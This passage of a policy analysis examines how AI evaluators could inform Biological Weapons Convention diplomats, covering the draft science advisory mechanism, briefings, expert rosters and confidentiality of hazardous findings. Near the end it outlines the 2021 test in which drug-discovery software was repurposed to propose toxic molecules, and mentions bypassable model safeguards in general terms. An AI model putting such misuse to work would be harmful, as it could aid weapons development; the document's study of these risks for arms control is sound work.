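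Nobody outside government would have a general right to submit evidence. Observers may send their views in writing, but only after the chair has admitted them. A developer with an important result and no invitation would have to persuade a government to submit it. An institute would have little difficulty submitting its results because it is already part of a government. In the October draft, the BWC Working Group also encourages countries to submit working papers on the risks and opportunities of new technology. Britain or Japan could attach a two-page summary from its institute to such a paper now, whether or not the mechanism is adopted.

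A working paper has to be safe for every government to read. The mechanism's own meetings would be closed, but the October draft has only one sentence on confidentiality and no procedure for handling secret documents. Until the members write such a procedure, evaluators should bring only findings they would be willing to publish.

Separately from the mechanism, the draft would also have the ISU collect views from a varied group of scientists and organise panel sessions within its existing budget. An evaluator could address diplomats this way, but nobody would have to write a report afterwards.

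### When a result would arrive

The members argued for much of the afternoon of 18 August about how often the mechanism should report, partly because of a misunderstanding. Meyer asked whether he could remove the brackets from a sentence about annual reports "for consideration by the Review Conference", which meets every five years. Several delegates agreed because they thought he meant to delete the words inside the brackets, then discovered that they had accepted annual reports for the conference.

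A British delegate objected that saving up five annual reports would seriously undermine the value of the advice. Panama and Singapore also wanted the members to hear about new developments every year. Russia cited Article XII of the BWC, which provides for Review Conferences to take account of new science and technology.

A small group led by Pakistan found a compromise the next day. The Review Group would report to States Parties every year, and the Review Conference would also receive a compilation covering five years, as CBW Events reported.

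Suppose the 2027 conference creates the mechanism and it follows the meeting calendar in the October draft. The Reporting Committee finishes its annual report in mid-September 2028. On 1 October, a developer releases a new model and an uplift study showing that it helps beginners much more than earlier models did.

| Step | Date | Time since release |
|---|---|---|
| States Parties receive the 2028 report, which omits the model | December 2028 | 2 months |
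| Review Group discusses the model | By mid-March 2029 | 5 months |
| Reporting Committee finishes its next report | September 2029 | 11 months |
| States Parties receive that report, if it goes straight to their annual meeting | December 2029 | 14 months |
| States Parties receive it, if the Review Group must first discuss it at its next yearly meeting | By mid-March 2030 | 17 months |
| States Parties receive it, if reports go only to the Review Conference | Late 2032 | About 4 years |

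The wait could be longer than four years under one version of the text, which had the committee submit a consolidated report in the year before each Review Conference. Without annual reports, a model released in January 2032 would miss the 2031 report, and its evaluation results would not arrive until the following conference, probably in 2037.

The possible delay until March 2030 comes from the August compromise, which sends reports through the Review Group. In the October draft, that group meets early in the year and the committee meets afterwards. A German delegate had pointed out the same problem in an earlier Iranian proposal. Members could avoid the delay by letting the Review Group clear the committee's report in writing each autumn.

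Annual reporting is better, but 14 months is still a long time in AI. If OpenAI kept replacing models as quickly as it replaced GPT-6 Astra, it would release five more before the report arrived. The mechanism could therefore be more useful for explaining trends, such as whether successive models have helped beginners with more kinds of laboratory tasks.

A temporary group could look at an urgent result sooner, but under the October draft its report would also go to the next annual meeting. The draft would let the ISU post the mechanism's findings online and send them to each country's contact point, so governments could read them before they meet.

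In the newer text, a paragraph that Meyer read out in August says the mechanism would monitor science and report to States Parties "upon their request". The equivalent sentence in the earlier October draft has no such condition, which could make early warning harder. If the phrase stays and members read it strictly, experts who notice a dangerous new ability might have to wait for a government to ask about it before they can report it. A standing request for news about AI would avoid this.

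Short updates between the annual reports would help too. At an event during the August session, people from other science advisory bodies shared their experience with BWC delegates. UNIDIR, which organised the event with the ISU, concluded that scientific advice has an effect only once someone has put it in terms diplomats can understand, and recommended short briefs and informal briefings. An evaluator could supply two pages every few months much more easily than a chapter every year.

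### AI as the first theme

Under the October draft, the Review Conference would decide on Cassidy Nelson's proposal to make AI and the life sciences the mechanism's first theme. Any country that wants that theme should start looking for support well before the 2027 meeting.

The theme fits the mechanism's proposed duties unusually well. These include advising on scientific risks, on benefits for the Convention, and on how countries govern new technology. AI is relevant to all three, which should appeal to governments that want the BWC to do more for peaceful biology. Topics could include what uplift studies have found so far and how AI helps laboratories detect outbreaks. The United States and Germany have also shown interest in AI's benefits, holding a side event in August on using it to implement the Convention.

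AI will compete with other subjects to be chosen as a theme. According to UNODA, the UN disarmament office, Panama, Peru and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security held another August event on mirror biology, the study of molecules, and possibly whole organisms, that are mirror images of those in known life. The organisers suggested the future mechanism as one way to follow the subject. AI is the more urgent choice because millions of people already use models that can answer questions about virology, while mirror organisms do not yet exist. The conference could adopt both themes.

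A better objection is that an AI report would be out of date by the time it was published, which is a reason to choose its topics carefully. A ranking of current models would be useless after 14 months, but an explanation of what a capability evaluation can and cannot prove would last much longer. The committee could begin with the questions that NTI's working group on evaluation practice is studying, such as when two test results are comparable. Its members could then interpret new results in the same way between reports.

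The theme would also affect who gets nominated. A government has a reason to consult its AI institute if the programme lists "AI and the life sciences", but will probably send a biologist if it lists only "developments in biology". However, if the conference chooses the theme and appoints the committee at the same meeting, governments will have picked their candidates before they know the theme. They could avoid this by agreeing on it informally a few months earlier.

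### The last week of negotiation

Delegates had formally or informally agreed on about 75 per cent of the whole draft report in February and 93.5 per cent in August. According to the United Nations transcript of the closing meeting, Meyer mentioned a comparison with climbing in the Himalayas, where the last steps are the problem.

Delegates had not agreed on the mechanism's regional and gender balance, the role of consensus, or how much the annual Meeting of States Parties may decide. The Meeting's powers could determine whether states parties can give the experts a new AI topic between Review Conferences.

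The final session opened on 7 December 2026. In a video message, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned that AI and biotechnology were making it easier to get the means to develop biological weapons. He also noted that the Convention has no permanent body to assess scientific developments, as The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reported. On the opening day, the members had not yet adopted the report and had until 11 December to do so.

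The Working Group can only recommend the mechanism, so even after adoption, a Review Conference or an earlier Special Conference would have to approve its creation. If the mechanism's chair has to compile the list of committee members before that conference, someone must appoint the chair before the mechanism exists. Guthrie suggests a one-off arrangement for the start.

If a conference in late 2027 approved everything, the Review Group could meet in early 2028 and the first annual report could arrive that December. Evaluators would have most of 2027 to prepare. An institute could ask its foreign ministry now who will choose the national expert, and offer a candidate or at least a briefing for the person chosen. Developers cannot nominate anyone, but they could tell governments which of their staff would be available as guest experts.

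If the negotiation fails, evaluators will have no yearly place on the BWC's calendar and no committee to read their work. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 Review Conference, warned in August that without agreement the process could implode and return members to where they stood in 2021. In CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), Guthrie doubts that many countries would spend another four years on a similar negotiation. He reports that individual delegates have begun to wonder about using a different forum, and he considers the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons, an obvious choice.

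The 2027 conference could still try to adopt the mechanism if the report is unfinished, since much of the text is ready. But members would probably raise the same objections again, and a new forum would take years to set up. Institutes that want to inform BWC members in 2027 should therefore plan on working papers and briefings, which they can use whether or not the negotiation succeeds.

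## Briefings on advanced AI for BWC members

Since August 2025, BWC members have been able to attend several voluntary events on AI, held online or beside the formal meetings in Geneva. An official from the EU AI Office addressed one in February 2026, and staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory were on the programme of another in August 2026. No programme lists a speaker from the British AI Security Institute or its American counterpart, CAISI. Most events covered policy or useful applications of AI. There is no clear evidence that any of them changed the negotiations.

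### The February 2026 session

On 5 February 2026, four days before the BWC Working Group began its eighth session, UNIDIR and the ISU held a 90-minute online session on the most advanced AI models. UNIDIR lists four speakers:

- Friederike Grosse-Holz of the EU AI Office's AI Safety Unit
- Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that assesses developers' safety practices
- Brian Tse of Concordia AI, the Beijing organisation that later helped launch NTI's group on evaluation practice
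- Cecil Abungu of the University of Cambridge

Grosse-Holz was the most important of the four for a link with AI evaluators, because the AI Office supervises developers' risk assessments under EU law. The events' programmes list no other official body of that kind.

The session was about policy, and its announced subjects were risk-based rules for AI, early oversight, international cooperation and the protection of peaceful biology. UNIDIR's description does not mention test results. UNIDIR chose a "problem–pathway" format, which pairs a concrete difficulty for the Convention with a practical way to address it. For example, a speaker might point out that most countries cannot test AI models themselves, and then propose that they share a testing centre.

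Policy was a sensible subject for diplomats about to spend a week negotiating. But they also needed some idea of what the models can do to judge how urgent the policies were, and ten minutes on one published uplift study would have helped.

UNIDIR posted a recording of the session but no written summary. Delegates who missed it have to watch an hour and a half of video, and governments that want to cite a speaker have no text to quote. The invitation was open to government representatives and experts interested in the BWC, so the speakers are unlikely to have discussed anything confidential.

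### The November panel and its written advice

The February session is part of a series that UNIDIR and the ISU run to explain new technology to diplomats. The series has no fixed timetable. UNIDIR's *Technical Briefs series on emerging technologies and the Biological Weapons Convention* says only that further sessions will follow "in due course".

An earlier session, on 26 November 2025, was about AI tools for designing molecules and organisms. According to UNIDIR's *How can the Biological Weapons Convention address the dual-use challenges* (2025), the panel covered the tools' current capabilities, the risks and policy responses. The speakers were Cassidy Nelson, Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe, Geoffrey Otim of SynBio Africa and Yensi Flores Bueso of University College Cork.

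Three of them also put their recommendations in writing. Besides proposing AI as the science advisory mechanism's first theme, Nelson suggested three changes and tied each to a numbered paragraph of the draft report:

- Countries would practise using AI to find a simulated treaty violation in trade data and other public information.
- Cloud computing and access to AI models would count as equipment that countries can give each other for peaceful biology.
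- Codes of conduct would cover AI engineers as well as laboratory scientists.

Otim wanted a shared safety framework for AI design tools, with common filters, levels of access and expectations for audits. Such a framework could make regular use of test results, although Otim did not say who would do the audits. Zakaria asked for the science advisory mechanism's findings on these tools to reach governments promptly so they could close gaps in their own controls. She worded her recommendation like a BWC document, beginning "States Parties are encouraged to ensure", and a delegation could have proposed it almost word for word.

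A page like this is much more useful to a negotiator than a recording. An AI safety institute could use the same format to present one finding, the confidence in it, and the paragraph of the draft it affects.

### Side events and the first developers

Other organisers have held AI events during the Working Group's sessions, mostly at lunchtime. NTI's *A Call to Action* (2025) advertises one about an expert statement on AI and biology, held on 13 August 2025 with Brian Tse among the three speakers. It was one of two side events that NTI (2025) planned for that session.

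The US State Department followed with a lunchtime panel on 12 February 2026 about using AI to improve the BWC and managing the biological risks of AI. UNODA (2026) describes the panellists as "experts from industry" but does not name them. United Nations' *BWC Industry and AI* (2026), the event's page, had no presentation materials. Neither source shows whether an AI developer took part.

The August 2026 session had the fullest programme, according to UNODA.

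| Date | Organiser | Speakers or hosts | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 August | UNODA and AI Safety Asia | Staff of both, the ISU and SEA Bio | A simulated biological emergency involving AI |
| 19 August | United States and Germany | Six people, listed without employers | AI tools for implementing the BWC |
| 20 August | Simon Institute for Longterm Governance | OpenAI, Anthropic, Shanghai AI Laboratory, Johns Hopkins | What current models can and cannot do |
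| 21 August | UNIDIR and the ISU | RAND, WHO, University of Hamburg and others | Practical tools for prevention and risk assessment |

The 20 August event came closest to the briefings that researchers have proposed. Sam Arnett of OpenAI, Justin Taylor of Anthropic and Xu Jia of the Shanghai laboratory were to tell States Parties how current models affect biological risk, how quickly that is changing and what the evidence does not yet support. The briefing was harder to dismiss as one country's view because it included a Chinese laboratory and two American companies.

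The briefing lasted only 45 minutes, from 9:00 to 9:45, before the morning's negotiations. If the four speakers had divided the time equally, each would have had about 11 minutes, with none left for the discussion the organisers had promised. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and its system card two weeks later, so delegates would have needed another briefing in September to ask about the results in the card.

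In the simulation, part of a series funded by the European Union, teams of diplomats worked through a fast-moving health emergency and then discussed how it related to the BWC. They needed no technical background. An exercise like this can show diplomats how hard it is to act on an uncertain finding, which a lecture rarely does.

At the 21 August event, RAND presented an index that grades the risk of AI biological tools, such as programs that design proteins, which helps governments decide which tools to worry about. UNIDIR says the aim is to spot high-risk capabilities early without restricting all research. Another project uses AI to detect whether someone has replaced the bacteria in an industrial process with a harmful strain. Both are useful, but members couldn't learn from either whether the newest chatbot can help a beginner make a biological weapon.

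### Routes into a BWC meeting

A side event needs an organiser and a room, but participation in the formal meeting depends on the rules of procedure, which classify participants by the kind of body they represent. The December 2025 BWC Meeting of States Parties recorded who attended in each capacity.

| Route | Participants in December 2025 | What an AI evaluator could do |
|---|---|---|
| National delegation | 119 delegations | Speak for the government, join drafting talks and help write a working paper |
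| UN body | UNIDIR and others | Attend with that body or help it organise a briefing |
| Observer from an international organisation | The EU, WHO, the International Atomic Energy Agency and three others applied | Attend, and speak if members accept it |
| Non-governmental organisation | 30 organisations and research institutes | Attend, and make a statement if members schedule an informal session |
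| Guest expert | None recorded | Speak at a side event or online session |

The simplest way for a government institute to brief BWC members is through its national delegation. Britain could register a scientist from the AI Security Institute as a delegate without any other country's permission. The scientist could then answer questions in the small, closed drafting groups. But delegates speak for their governments, so the foreign ministry would have to approve what the scientist says. Speaking time is also short. CBW Events reported that at the February session, Meyer gave delegations three minutes for their first comment on a paragraph and two for a second. In that time, a scientist could explain one result by leaving out most of the method.

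An EU AI Office official could attend with the European Union, which takes part as an observer. Members decide on observers' attendance at the start of a session, according to CBW Events' *The opening day of the Seventh Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025). Russia has repeatedly objected to observers' right to address BWC meetings, so the official might be admitted but face a dispute over speaking. An EU member state could avoid this by adding the official to its own delegation.

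Non-governmental groups depend even more on the timetable. The BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Provisional programme of work* (2025) scheduled an informal session for their statements on Tuesday 16 December, but members never adopted the programme, and the meeting closed the day before.

AI companies fit none of these categories well. They are not international organisations, and a company employee on a national delegation would have to speak for that country. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore needed a host, and the Simon Institute acted as one. Until the science advisory mechanism exists, invitations to guest experts will usually come from event organisers.

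### Easy to organise and easy to miss

No member can veto voluntary briefings, which is a great advantage. They can also follow each other quickly. The November and February sessions were ten weeks apart, while a finding might take a year or more to pass through the science advisory mechanism.

Briefings are also cheap, since an online session needs only a few speakers, a moderator and a video link. The speakers need not agree on a text, so an evaluator can report an uncertain result honestly without 189 governments negotiating the wording.

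Getting the right people to attend is much harder. The December 2025 meeting drew 119 delegations, but 70 members sent none, and a talk in a Geneva conference room would not have reached them. Online sessions can include officials in their capitals, but the February session began at 13:15 Geneva time, which is after midnight in Fiji. UNIDIR's account of its August events does not include the number of diplomats who attended.

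Even delegates who attend in person may miss briefings because events overlap. At lunchtime on 21 August, UNIDIR's event on practical tools ran at the same time as a RAND event on emerging biological risks, so a one-person delegation could not attend both. Organisers could at least avoid scheduling two technical events in the same slot.

The audience also depends on donors. Canada, France, Kazakhstan, the Philippines, the United Kingdom and the European Union funded the ISU's sponsorship programme, which brought 33 experts from developing countries to the August session. These experts are an obvious audience for AI briefings because they can share the information with ministries at home that have no AI institute to consult. Many of them may not attend without this funding.

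The arrangement also relies heavily on a few people. Clarissa Rios Rojas of the ISU moderated the November and February sessions, spoke at the August simulation and is the contact for side events. The series could easily lapse if she changed jobs.

Delegates also move on. Before the 2022 Review Conference, several people and organisations put considerable effort into teaching diplomats how science advice works. Guthrie estimated that by February 2026 perhaps only a handful of those diplomats were still serving as delegates. If postings last three years, about a third of an audience leaves each year, so a briefing on AI would need repeating annually even if the technology did not change.

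Speakers also don't have to return, so a developer can accept an invitation in a year when its safeguards have tested well and decline after an embarrassing result. The organisers could reduce this problem by inviting the same developers and institutes every year and publishing the names of those who decline. This might drive some speakers away, so the organisers would be wise to start by simply asking for an annual update.

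### Signs of an effect

The public record of the negotiations does not show that a briefing on AI changed the draft report. No delegation cited such a briefing, and no new sentence on AI in the draft matches a speaker's proposal.

Nelson's proposal on codes of conduct is a small test because it concerned a particular passage, which also refers to the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, a set of principles for responsible biological research. In August 2026, according to CBW Events, the United States wanted to delete the sentence on the guidelines, Iran wanted to "take note" of them and China would accept nothing weaker than "acknowledge". Guthrie does not mention any proposal to add AI engineers. He reports only a selection of each day's debate, but he would probably have included a change with wide support.

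Meyer warned about AI-designed viruses when he opened the August session on Monday, and the compromise on annual scientific reports came on Wednesday. The developers were not due to speak until Thursday, so their talks did not prompt either one.

On Thursday, a member of the OPCW's 25-member Scientific Advisory Board described the board at a lunchtime event. On Friday, delegates agreed on paragraphs about the composition of the BWC's own Reporting Committee. The talk may have helped, but delegates had already settled on a maximum of 25 members in February.

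Briefings may have more influence before governments fix their positions. The training in science advice came before the 2022 Review Conference, which then asked for recommendations on a science advisory mechanism. Guthrie does not claim that the training led to the request, but diplomats who understood the idea plausibly found it easier to support. By August 2026 the Working Group had moved from discussing concepts to arguing about legal wording, and a talk on AI capabilities had little chance of changing the text.

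The months before the 2027 Review Conference offer a better opportunity, since governments will be writing new instructions for their delegations. A speaker who wants to influence those instructions should follow the talk with a working paper, submitted through a friendly government. Such a paper would have had very little competition in August, because members had submitted only one when that session opened, an Iranian text on attacks against medical and biological facilities.

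## Shared lists of experts

A joint expert roster would be a standing list of experts shared by treaty bodies and AI evaluators. It would preserve knowledge of whom to invite to briefings, which is often lost when an organiser leaves.

There seems to be no detailed public plan for a roster that serves both AI evaluators and weapons treaty bodies. The closest proposal, described by Revill, Anand and Persi Paoli (2021) in *Exploring Science and Technology Review Mechanisms Under the Biological Weapons Convention*, was for the BWC alone. In 2019 Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden suggested a scientific forum of 21 members, which could call on a wider list of experts for specific expertise. The ISU could manage the list, which would have up to 20 people from each of the BWC's three regional groups.

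### What a roster would add

An organiser arranging a one-off talk has to find a speaker, check who employs them and often wait for the employer's permission. This is manageable for a side event months away, but too slow when a delegation wants to know within days whether a new model matters. The keeper of a roster would do most of this work in advance. A roster would also widen the choice of speakers, since organisers tend to invite people they have already met.

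The ISU has few staff and no responsibility for chemical weapons, while the OPCW does not cover viruses and bacteria. UNIDIR looks like the best choice to begin with. It is an autonomous institute within the UN, already runs AI briefings with the ISU, and could start a list without asking 189 governments to agree. Its main weakness is that it relies on voluntary funding, so the list might end if donors lose interest.

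### The trial in Trieste

The InterAcademy Partnership, a network of about 150 academies of science, engineering and medicine, has already tried to assemble experts of this kind. In 2023 and 2024, it worked with the US National Academies to simulate the BWC's proposed science advisory mechanism, using AI in the life sciences as the subject. The exercise tested an advisory body, but it required finding and choosing experts from many countries, as a shared list would.

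The organisers picked the topic themselves because AI was attracting much attention in 2023. They kept it broad and used the first, open stage to narrow it. According to InterAcademy Partnership's *Proof of Concept Meeting on a BWC Scientific Advisory Body* (2024), they found experts through the academies, BWC members and their own contacts. They put scientific credentials ahead of nationality and sought a balance of regions, genders and career stages. They had much more freedom in choosing experts than the draft BWC rules would allow, since those rules leave nearly all nominations to governments.

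The open stage took place online on 14 November 2023. The organisers held two sessions with the same agenda to suit different time zones, and more than 75 experts from 40 countries took part, according to InterAcademy Partnership's *Towards a Scientific Advisory Body for the Biological Weapons Convention*.

For the small-group stage, the organisers invited 38 participants from 32 countries to Trieste, Italy, on 27 and 28 February 2024, along with 20 online observers. After three briefings and a general discussion, the participants split into two groups, which both discussed how AI could help or harm international cooperation and security under the BWC. Participants wore personal name tags as a reminder that they were there as individuals and not for their countries. A science adviser drafted the report overnight, and the participants revised and accepted it. They did not try to agree on recommendations.

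The InterAcademy Partnership's *Exploring possible impact of AI on Biosecurity and International Cooperation* (2024) describes language models and biological design tools as highly relevant to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). It identifies protein design as an immediate concern because someone could misuse it to design toxins. But AI produces only digital outputs, and making a weapon would still require laboratories, equipment and skilled people. The paper notes that there were no reported attempts to develop a biological weapon with AI. It also describes benefits for vaccine development, disease surveillance and the review of countries' confidence-building reports.

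The participants thought BWC members would benefit from a primer on AI, a continuous review of the subject, and a temporary working group to look at particular risks and benefits.

Some of their conclusions are now out of date. They said that AI models could not come up with research questions by reasoning, and that protein design tools did not scale up to viruses. By August 2026, Meyer was citing public reports that researchers had designed viruses with AI. A roster would let BWC members ask experts the same questions every year.

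The organisers judged their own trial a success but reported difficulties. They had planned one meeting but needed two. Some participants needed visas. The drafting was done overnight, but would probably take an established board a month. The subject also required expertise from outside the life sciences, and having observers present made it harder to balance openness with confidentiality.

A more serious problem is that the open stage did little to narrow the topic, though the organisers do not count this as a failure. The online sessions discussed the possible benefits and risks of AI for global biosecurity. The Trieste meeting had a topic at least as broad, the benefits and risks of AI for biosecurity and international cooperation, and the two groups there raised many of the same points again. The Trieste report treats the repetition as a sign of the subject's complexity, but it may also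 be that a question this broad gets broad answers regardless of who takes part.

AI testers had no prominent role either. None of the 11 officers and speakers named in the report came from an AI developer or an AI safety institute, and its account of the discussions includes no test scores. The organisers would have learned more about how experts can help the BWC by asking a narrower question, such as what one published uplift study proves.

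### The UN and OPCW models

The UN Secretary-General already has a large roster for investigating the alleged use of chemical or biological weapons. Any UN member can report a suspected attack, and the Secretary-General can then send a team to the site. The UN has no permanent investigators for this, so it relies on experts and laboratories that governments have nominated, according to UNODA's *Secretary-General's Mechanism for Investigation of Alleged Use of Chemical and Biological Weapons*. The OPCW handles most chemical cases, and UNODA has recently concentrated on preparing for biological ones.

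In July 2026 the roster had 649 qualified experts who could join an investigation team, 139 expert consultants who could advise on running one, and 102 laboratories (UNODA, *The Secretary-General's Mechanism*, July 2026 newsletter).

The OPCW's temporary working groups are much smaller. Under Article VIII of the CWC, the Director-General can set them up in consultation with the Scientific Advisory Board, and States Parties may submit lists of experts. Governments could therefore suggest AI evaluators to the OPCW under the existing rules.

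| | UN Secretary-General's roster | OPCW temporary working groups |
|---|---|---|
| Who nominates | UN member states | States Parties may submit names |
| Who vets | Governments choose; UNODA checks the information they supply | The Director-General, in consultation with the board |
| Who trains | UNODA, with partners such as INTERPOL and national health institutes | Guest speakers briefed the AI group |
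| Who pays | Voluntary donors, including Canada, Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom | The European Union and the United States for the AI group; China hosted one meeting |

Experts on a shared list also need training. For the UN roster, UNODA has organised seven basic training courses since 2022, and 16 experts attended the latest, in Johannesburg in July. If the others were about the same size, the seven courses trained roughly 112 people, about one in six of the qualified experts, although some experts had earlier training.

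Nomination is also weak evidence of ability. *Strengthening the United Nations Secretary-General's Mechanism to an alleged use of bioweapons* reports that little was known before 2017 about what the nominated laboratories could do. Germany started a project to find out and to improve their skills, and it now sends them samples to analyse. Whoever keeps an AI roster would have the same problem if they took a government's word that a nominee understood AI testing. They could instead ask candidates to explain a published test result.

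UNODA also runs an annual exercise to see which experts respond and are available. Governments can ask how their own nominees did, according to UNODA's January newsletter, *The Secretary-General's Mechanism* (2026). An AI roster should include the same kind of exercise, but more than once a year, because AI specialists change jobs often. In October 2025 UNODA held its first refresher course, for a group that included experts who had taken basic training more than five years earlier. AI experts would need refresher training sooner, because someone who last studied AI models five years ago would be of little use.

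Funding is a weakness of both models. In January UNODA warned that its 2026 funding had become less predictable because of donors' own constraints. The United Kingdom helped by contributing another USD 847,500 in March, but whether a roster works should not depend on a single donor's decision.

UNODA could add AI specialists to its roster of experts, since it already tells governments each year which kinds of expertise it would welcome. These specialists would be useful if investigators suspected that an attacker had used an AI model. But the roster is meant for investigations of alleged attacks, and using it to find experts who can explain a system card to diplomats would probably require new rules.

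This is a bad time to reopen those rules. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, reported in *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026) that Russia and 17 other countries, including China and Iran, asked the Secretary-General in October 2026 to review the rules. The report says the core principles and procedures have not changed since 1990, although UNODA notes that expert meetings in 2007 led to updated technical appendices. A separate AI roster would avoid this dispute.

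### Who could be on the list

Few people know both AI testing and weapons science. Revill and colleagues cite research on the World Health Organization's advisory committees that found a similar shortage in other highly technical fields, where putting geographical balance first can mean missing the necessary expertise. The easiest solution is to call on people in pairs, as Anthropic did in its crop-disease exercise.

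Many AI specialists work for developers, but one expert interviewed by Revill and colleagues thought an independent body could still include industry scientists. Specialists outside these companies also have ties to them. SecureBio, for example, needs OpenAI's cooperation to test OpenAI's models before release. Government scientists may face a different kind of pressure, since an earlier study found that some members of the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board had very close relationships with their national delegations. The keeper of the list therefore needs to know every expert's interests, whoever employs them.

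Geographical imbalance is harder to fix. UNODA still describes Africa, Asia-Pacific, and Latin America and the Caribbean as under-represented on its roster, and AI evaluators are concentrated in even fewer countries than biologists are. A quota like the one in the 2019 proposal could leave places empty or fill them with people who know little about AI testing. But governments would be unlikely to accept a list of American and British experts. In the survey by Revill and colleagues, 37 of 40 governments rated geographical representation as important or essential for a BWC science body, and 39 of 41 said the same of technical expertise.

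A better approach would be to recruit biologists and chemists from every region and teach them to read AI test results. The training could take place online. In May 2026 UNODA moved its course on transporting dangerous substances online for the first time and found that this made it cheaper and easier to attend.

Security clearances are another difficulty because they generally do not transfer between countries. A British clearance does not automatically let someone see American secrets, and UNIDIR could not grant access to either country's secrets. Two experts working on the same question might therefore be unable to discuss a test result. Limiting the roster's experts to public information would avoid this problem, but they could not then help with secret findings.

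### One roster entry and one call

As an illustration, suppose that UNIDIR keeps a list of 40 people. Ten test AI models, and the other 30 are biologists, chemists or former weapons inspectors. This is an invented entry for one of the testers:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Work | Designs biology tests for AI models at a non-profit in Singapore |
| Can advise on | Whether a test result supports a developer's conclusion |
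| Cannot advise on | Weapons programmes |
| How she joined | Applied directly; passed an exercise in interpreting a published result |
| Interests | Worked for developer A until June 2025; owns no shares in AI companies |
| Restriction | No advice on developer A's models before June 2028 |
| Information | Public material only |
| Last check | January 2027; next due in July 2027 |

An open call, in which experts apply directly, gives the keeper of the list more people to choose from than government nominations do. Some governments may dislike this, but they would not have to use the list.

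A call could work like this:

1. A delegation, the ISU, the OPCW or an AI safety institute sends UNIDIR a written question about public information.
2. Within a day, UNIDIR chooses one AI tester and one biologist, chemist or former inspector, from different regions. Neither may have recent ties to the developer or its direct competitors.
3. Both confirm that they are free and that their interests have not changed.
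4. Within a week, they write two pages on what the evidence shows, how sure they are and where they disagree.
5. UNIDIR sends the answer to whoever asked and publishes it.

In March 2027 a developer publishes an uplift study, and a one-person delegation to the Biological Weapons Convention asks whether it supports the developer's claims. No single expert needs to know both subjects, because a tester from Singapore can judge the study's design and a biologist from Brazil can judge whether the laboratory task resembles a real obstacle to making a weapon.

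The conflict-of-interest rule makes the list much shorter. If six of the ten testers have ties to the developer or its competitors, four remain. If each has an even chance of being free in a given week, at least one will be available about 94 per cent of the time. But if two questions arrive in the same week and UNIDIR wants a different tester for each, the chance of finding both falls to 69 per cent. Ten testers would be enough for occasional questions, but not for a busy week after several model releases.

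The procedure only partly solves the geographical problem. The biologist could come from almost anywhere, but the AI tester would usually come from one of a few countries. UNIDIR could improve this over time by having newly trained experts work alongside experienced testers.

The list would also help treaty bodies more than AI safety institutes. An institute could ask a former inspector about a test it had published, but it could not send unpublished questions or secret results through a public procedure. It would still have to rely on specialists with clearance from its own government for that material.

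## Confidentiality and hazardous information

A roster limited to public information leaves the most sensitive findings with whoever produced them. Developers and AI safety institutes may withhold a finding because it would reveal a company's secrets, because a government has classified it, or because it is an information hazard, meaning true information that could cause harm if it spread. The treaty bodies also differ in what they can keep secret. The OPCW has detailed rules for confidential material, while much of the BWC's formal business takes place in public.

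### Why evaluators withhold findings

Commercial secrecy protects a developer from its competitors. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic cut most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

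A diplomat rarely needs that kind of detail, so the secret material can go to a trusted reader, an outsider who promises not to disclose it and tells everyone else whether the conclusion holds. METR has already done this. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR staff drew on five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version of a risk report, and they tried to mark each conclusion that relied on non-public evidence.

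National classification protects a government's secrets. If an institute designs a test around what its intelligence agencies know about a foreign weapons programme, the result could reveal that knowledge. Only the government that classified the material can release it, even if the developer consents. The remedy is to write a second version at the start that can be released. Intelligence agencies sometimes put a "tear line" in a report and let recipients pass on only the text below it.

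Information hazards are different because the danger doesn't depend on who owns the information. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines them as risks from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. If a model gave workable instructions for a weapon, publishing them would be just as dangerous even if the developer and the government had given permission. Sharing them only with trusted readers is also a weaker remedy here, because each reader could leak them. It is better to remove the dangerous detail permanently.

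Flaws in a model's safeguards are a partial exception. A method of bypassing the safeguards becomes much less dangerous once the developer fixes the flaw, unless it also works on other models. A short delay in disclosure therefore removes most of the risk.

| What the finding contains | Who can release it | Remedy | How long the problem lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial secrets | The developer | A trusted reader bound by contract | Until competitors catch up |
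| Classified material | The government that classified it | A separate version for release | Until that government declassifies it |
| A flaw in safeguards | The developer, after a fix | Delay | Usually days or weeks |
| Knowledge useful for making a weapon | Nobody, safely | Remove the detail | Indefinitely |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing everything relevant to its safety work. Some of the information could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive. Both reasons are reasonable, but a reader who sees only a blacked-out paragraph can't tell which applies. A developer could also use the safety reason to hide an embarrassing result. Treaty bodies should therefore ask evaluators to label each redaction with its reason, which would reveal very little about the withheld text.

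### The 2021 drug-discovery test

The best-known attempt to tell arms control specialists about a hazardous AI result came from Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American firm that uses AI to look for medicines. In 2021 Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical threats, invited the firm to its conference on arms control and new science to discuss how someone might misuse such technology. The firm's staff had not thought seriously about this before, so they tested whether their software would propose toxic molecules.

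Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues (2022) reported in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* that drug-discovery software had proposed about 40,000 molecules in less than six hours. The software predicted that all of them would be highly toxic, and they included some known chemical weapons. The researchers presented the result at a conference about six months before they published it. The article described the exercise in general terms and did not list the new molecules. The company that ran the exercise did not make any of the molecules.

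As precautions, the paper also suggested that companies offer their models through a controlled online service instead of giving out the software, and that a hotline be set up for researchers to report suspected misuse to the authorities. The hotline was an early version of the link that later proposals have tried to create, although it was for reporting people's behaviour rather than test results.

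Critics objected that listing molecules on a computer is far from making a weapon. The software only predicted toxicity, and some predictions were probably wrong. Someone would still have to work out how to make a molecule, obtain the materials and survive handling it. Existing chemical weapons are deadly enough that new ones might add little to the threat. These are good objections to the headlines about 40,000 new weapons, but they don't refute the article's more modest claim that ordinary drug-discovery software can be misused.

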